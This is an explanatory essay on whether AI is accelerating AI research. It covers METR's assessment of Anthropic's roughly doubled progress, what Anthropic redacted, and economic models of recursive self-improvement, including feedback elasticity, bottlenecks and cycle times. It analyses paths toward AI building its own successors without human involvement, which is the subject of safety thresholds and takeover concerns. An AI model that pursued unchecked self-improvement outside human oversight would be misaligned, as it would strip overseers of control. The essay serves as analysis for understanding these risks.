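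These findings all concern tasks with clear answers, which benchmarks can score, so Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts that they tell us much about more complex work. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR study of public models, found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

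### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the speed of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would have supplied 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the speed would have reached only 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

This is the weakest of METR's main figures, because it is a subjective estimate and Anthropic's staff disagree on how much of the acceleration is due to AI. One said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, but thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

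Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI, the research group that built the original index, found that the best score on it began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. At roughly that time, the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning and the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR's baseline starts at about the same time, so the new acceleration comes on top of that one. But the earlier case shows that a new way of training can nearly double the pace. The 80% can't be checked without the evidence METR used to rule out a similar change in 2026.

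Anthropic's employees report a much larger speedup than METR measured. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

A 12-fold speedup for researchers and a doubling of progress could both be right. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gives a two-step argument for this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

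AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose each normally doubles what a laboratory can do in a year, for a total of two doublings. To progress twice as fast, the laboratory needs four doublings a year. If computing power still supplies one, algorithms have to supply three, which means improving three times as fast as before. Cotra puts the figure between 2 and 3.

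The second step is that finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. In Cotra's simple model both matter equally:

speed of finding better algorithms ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, researchers have to get 9 times as much done to find improvements 3 times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

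That is close to the 12 from the polls, but the agreement could easily be luck. Researchers would need to be only about 5 times as productive if their work mattered twice as much as experiments, and 27 times as productive if it mattered half as much. The argument does show that doubling overall progress is a bigger effect than it sounds. It doesn't settle whether the speedup can keep itself going. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, changed his mind less about that than about how soon AI will automate AI research.

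### What Anthropic kept out of the report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted information.

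According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader would need these to check the 80% figure. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together.

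METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

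Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra summarises as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the same document, where it called a factor above 2 plausible but thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

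METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that by November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

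### Work that people still do

People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on, decide which results to trust and recognise when an approach has failed. Anthropic calls this "research taste" and considers it people's main remaining advantage. One employee said that people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR similarly reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. But researchers told METR about "signs of life", early results that suggest such contributions could come soon.

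Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because big new ideas are years apart and most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. This is a reasonable account of the last few years, but somebody still has to decide what to scale up and whether a fix has worked. The evidence that Claude succeeds at such work also comes partly from Claude. Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged each session.

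Data from other companies suggest that benchmarks make AI look more independent than it is in daily research. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. Anthropic cites a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google found on real work inside their companies, at 80% reliability. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

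The comparison is rough because Naam's benchmark figures are converted from one index to another. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If the same is true at Anthropic, its models' ability to do research alone may not be growing twice as fast, even though their benchmark scores are.

Some of the remaining work is checking. Claude now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. This is useful because some very good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would also have missed the other two thirds.

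## What recursive self-improvement requires

Recursive self-improvement can slow down, so the doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't show whether AI progress can keep speeding itself up. The best-known argument for acceleration doesn't account for this possibility.

### Good's argument

The argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons roughly as follows:

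1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Line 1 is a definition, and hardly anyone would dispute line 2. Line 3 follows, at least if people built the machine. It designs machines better than they do, so it should be able to design one better than itself. But line 4 doesn't follow, because the successor may be only slightly better, and the one after that may take far longer to build.

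Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could easily be false. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would be more intelligent than the last, but none would ever be more than about 21% above the starting point. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems aren't always better designers.

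### Seed AI

Good's machines design other machines, while the idea of an AI that rewrites itself owes more to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the mailing-list post *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claims to have invented the term "seed AI" and defines it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. It would redesign itself, use its new intelligence to do so again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could invent a fast way to build more hardware. *Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, adds that it does this without human intervention.

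This definition suits symbolic AI, in which a system's abilities are written in its code. According to LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, neural networks would have more difficulty improving themselves than systems designed for the purpose. That is true of editing their own weights, but Good's older version, in which a machine designs its successor, applies equally well to trained systems. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

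Yudkowsky later treated the missing premise as a question of quantity. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Similarly, an AI that puts its abilities into improving itself might get back more than it put in, or it might get back less, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle".

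### Three current definitions

People now use "recursive self-improvement" in at least three ways, as METR points out in a note on the term:

- Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models.
- Anthropic reserves it for full automation. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company's description of a future in which each Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement".
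- Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

The work at Anthropic in 2026 meets the first definition but not the second, since people still choose the problems and judge the results. Nobody knows yet whether it meets the third. Whether recursive self-improvement has begun therefore depends on which definition is used.

### Measuring the strength of the feedback

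In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the term and ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or computers. Their economic model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method can train an AI model to the same level with half the computing power. By one simple measure, based on matching the 2019 model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

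The model also uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a laboratory hires 1% more researchers and makes discoveries 0.6% faster, the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers is 0.6.

The total feedback, E, is the percentage rise in the rate of progress when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% and outside inputs stay the same. The rate of progress here is the amount of efficiency gained per month. The growth rate is that amount divided by the current level, so it changes in proportion to

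(efficiency)^(E − 1)

If E is 1, the growth rate stays constant and progress is exponential. If E is 0.8, a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63. If E is 1.2, the same gain multiplies it by 10^0.2, or about 1.58. Suppose efficiency at first triples every year, which means it doubles about every seven and a half months. After the tenfold gain, doubling takes about twelve months if E is 0.8 and under five if E is 1.2.

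Recursion happens in both cases. With E at 0.8, the tenfold gain still makes monthly progress 6.3 times as large. But the level is ten times as high, so the same percentage gain takes longer.

E combines two effects:

E = d + a × c

The direct effect, d, measures how much existing algorithms make the next ones easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also affect progress indirectly, by making AI more capable. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI capability by c%, and a 1% improvement in capability raises the rate of progress by a%. If d is 0.5, c is 2 and a is 0.15, then E is 0.8. If AI becomes more useful in research and a rises to 0.35, E becomes 1.2.

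According to Cunningham and colleagues, the direct effect alone is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady growth has needed more and more research effort. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, the effect that runs through AI has to make up the difference.

Yudkowsky once argued that self-improvement "should either flatline or blow up", because only a precise law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. In this model, steady exponential growth does require E to be exactly 1, but small departures from 1 take a long time to have a noticeable effect. If E is 0.95 or 1.05, a tenfold gain changes the growth rate by only about a tenth.

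### The 15% threshold

To estimate E, economists would need to know how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. Nobody has measured this well, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large the effect would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. They use two estimates:

- Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research effort (people and computing power) has also roughly tripled. In the long run, then, a given percentage rise in effort brings about the same percentage rise in efficiency.
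- A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Acceleration sustains itself only if those 15 points raise research effort more than tenfold, or about 17% per point (15% with continuous compounding). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 17% more productive.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in a survey about Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is an observed gain of about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, 15 points would raise research effort about 3.7-fold, well short of tenfold.

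Even 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold figure comes from the staff's own estimates and measures their work, which is only one part of research.

But 9% is an average, and the later points may have raised productivity more than the earlier ones. If the first eight points made research 1.2 times as productive, the last eight must have made it another 3.3 times as productive to reach the fourfold total. That is about 16% per point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

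The threshold is also uncertain. One of the estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. Another estimate, 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, raises the threshold to about 18%. The comparison of 9% with 15% is the best available, but it is weak evidence.

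Feedback below the threshold can still produce a lot of progress. At 9% per point, a tenfold gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 3.7-fold, then 2.1-fold, then 1.5-fold, and so on. These gains multiply to almost 200-fold before the effect dies out. Lambert's phrase "lossy self-improvement" suits a loop like this, which loses part of the gain in each cycle.

### Bottlenecks in the loop

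E can change over time. It is likely to fall if AI makes one research input plentiful while other essential inputs stay scarce.

Human judgement may be one scarce input. METR gave AI agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and measured how much improvement each extra dollar bought. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 per 1% of speedup, and extra spending on it kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the results fit the pattern among the self-editing agents, which fixed the easy faults first.

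Progress can also stop because the part of the system that AI improves has little room left for improvement. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, further optimization can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which E exceeds 1 while AI works through the problems it is good at, then falls again.

The computing power available for experiments is another likely limit. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Suppose AI gives a laboratory ten times as much research labour but no more chips. If progress depends equally on labour and experiments, and one can fully replace the other, research goes about 5.5 times as fast. If the two multiply, as in Cotra's square-root formula, it goes 3.2 times as fast. If every idea needs a fixed amount of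 experimentation, it goes no faster.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which of these is closest to the truth by comparing how much labour and computing power companies used as the relative prices of the two changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. It is unclear whether researchers need bigger experiments as models get bigger. If they do, they will be able to run fewer and fewer useful tests on a fixed supply of chips.

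Some better algorithms may help only if there is more computing power for training. In an extreme case, capability is T × min(A, T), where T is the computing power for training, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 leaves it at 10,000, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. There is good evidence that recent progress has favoured large training runs, but that may be because companies were planning large runs. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

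Researchers disagree about whether a lack of data could hold back recursive self-improvement. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of text. Filtering seems to be a one-time gain, but much of the newer data consists of tasks for reinforcement learning, which AI could help write. Other researchers argue that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data, in which case data won't become a bottleneck.

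Better models earn more revenue, which could ease several of these limits by paying for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of the 15% calculation, partly because it is slower. The added chips would also have to be housed in data centres, and local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 such projects in the first three months of 2026.

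### The time each cycle takes

The speed of a self-improvement loop depends on how long each cycle takes as well as how much each cycle gains. Yudkowsky's example is the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Its neutron multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released later, as fission products decayed. If k had been 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

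The cycles in AI research vary even more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts them at decades for a new chipmaking technology, months for a better way of training models and seconds for a change to a harness. The fast cycles cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own harness around the same model will probably run out of improvements soon.

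In some models of an intelligence explosion, AI capability reaches infinity at a definite date. Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer, gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

This works only if the time per cycle shrinks towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. If every doubling took at least a month, for example, speed would never become infinite, which rules out the most extreme forecasts. But once doublings reached that minimum, speed would still double every month and increase about 4,000-fold in a year.

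If each cycle raises capability by the same proportion, which Ord finds plausible, an intelligence explosion might go through four phases. Growth would be exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI shortened the cycles, then become exponential again at a much higher speed, and finally level off.

If E stays above 1 in the model from Cunningham and colleagues, efficiency reaches infinity in finite time, because the model treats feedback as continuous. Ord shows that a minimum cycle time prevents this, though growth can still be faster than exponential. Measurements of E also cover only the range of capability that AI has passed through so far. A measured value above 1 is therefore evidence for an explosion but not proof, and a value below 1 doesn't rule one out.

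### Forecasts from the current speedup

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled has already led to a dramatic forecast. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". (Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best human ability.)

The forecast is conditional, and Cotra explains why compounding isn't automatic. Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Unless chip purchases also speed up, AI has to help researchers more each month to keep progress at its new speed. With a constant tenfold boost, progress would slow down again.

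Reports from Anthropic's staff give a rough check on whether the boost is growing fast enough. In March 2026 they estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, and in October about twelve times. By dprkay's trend, the company's models gained about 17 points in those seven months, so the boost grew about 7% per point. If the true figure in March was only twofold, the boost grew about 11% per point. Both rates are below the 15% threshold, though the calculation relies on informal polls and assumes that Anthropic's version of the index uses the same scale as the original.

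The speedup doesn't show that E exceeds 1 either, because E describes what happens when outside inputs stay the same, and at Anthropic they changed. If E is 0.8, a tenfold rise in efficiency cuts the growth rate to 0.63 times its starting value. But if the company meanwhile triples the people and chips it puts into research, and progress is proportional to that effort, the growth rate ends up at 1.9 times its starting value. This matches the acceleration in METR's main analysis, even though the feedback is too weak to sustain it.

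METR is confident that the speedup didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. But the chips that run experiments and agents are outside inputs too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of what looks like better AI is therefore the result of paying to run more of it.

Acceleration may also be limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for self-improvement to continue. Chalmers similarly argued in 2010 that gains in programming ability might lead to further gains, but that other abilities would grow with it only as far as they depend on it. An AI that keeps getting better at speeding up training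 code might not get much better at running a company.

Earlier forecasts varied a lot, partly because they were about different events. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power (algorithms and chips combined) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about full automation, which could happen with E still below 1.

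A speedup can matter even if it doesn't lead to further speedups. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the effect then stopped growing, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### Whether an AI must rewrite its own source code

A program does not need to rewrite its own source code to improve itself recursively, and doing so is not enough by itself. The formula for E does not depend on where the change takes place. If a model helps to train a successor that is better at the same work, the loop is complete even though the first model's code and weights never changed. SEAL also became better at writing its own training data, up to a point, without editing any code.

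Yampolskiy's self-compiling compiler, which soon stops getting faster, shows that rewriting isn't enough.

The online discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" form, in which AI researchers build a better AI, from a "hard" one, in which an AI redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. The hard form could run much faster, because an edit can take seconds while training a successor takes months. It would also avoid the risk that a successor trained from scratch might not share its predecessor's goals. Forecasts about seed AI that rely on either difference don't automatically apply to a company that uses Claude to train the next Claude.

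### Whether an AI must understand its own weights

An AI doesn't have to understand its own weights to improve itself. Gradient descent finds useful changes to billions of weights without anybody knowing what most of them do, and people have built better models this way for more than a decade. An AI that does their job can propose new data, settings or training methods and test the results. Evolution is an even clearer case because, as Chalmers notes, it produced human intelligence without foresight.

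Understanding its own workings wouldn't be enough for an AI to keep improving itself. It might know what every one of its neurons does and still not know which changes would make it better at algebra. Even if it found some useful changes, it might run out of them, just as a programmer can understand a sorting program completely and have no way left to speed it up.

If an AI could read its weights as easily as source code, it could replace some training runs with direct edits, which would shorten each cycle of self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model is an early example of such an edit.

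### Whether research must be fully automated

Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement includes full automation of research, but the definition used here doesn't require it, since an AI that does half the research can still make its successor better at that half. Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't strictly require full automation either, because the condition is only that human labour doesn't grow, and a fixed number of people could still be working.

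A fixed number of people would probably become a bottleneck. If every important decision has to wait for the same fifty researchers, faster AI will eventually stop helping. Lasting acceleration would then require AI to take over those decisions or reduce the number needed. So full automation may be necessary for a long acceleration, even though a short one can start without it.

Full automation isn't sufficient for acceleration. Ord describes a model from earlier work in which AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips:

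rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of AI researchers, A is algorithmic efficiency and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. That makes

E = 1 + λ − β

In a laboratory where λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, E is 1.2 and progress accelerates. In a second laboratory with the two values swapped, E is 0.8 and the growth rate keeps falling, even though no person works there and every generation of AI builds a better one.

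The model counts only efficiency gains, which increase the number of AI researchers. Those researchers might also become more intelligent, which would add to E. The size of that addition depends on how strongly greater intelligence speeds up research, which Cunningham and colleagues couldn't measure directly.
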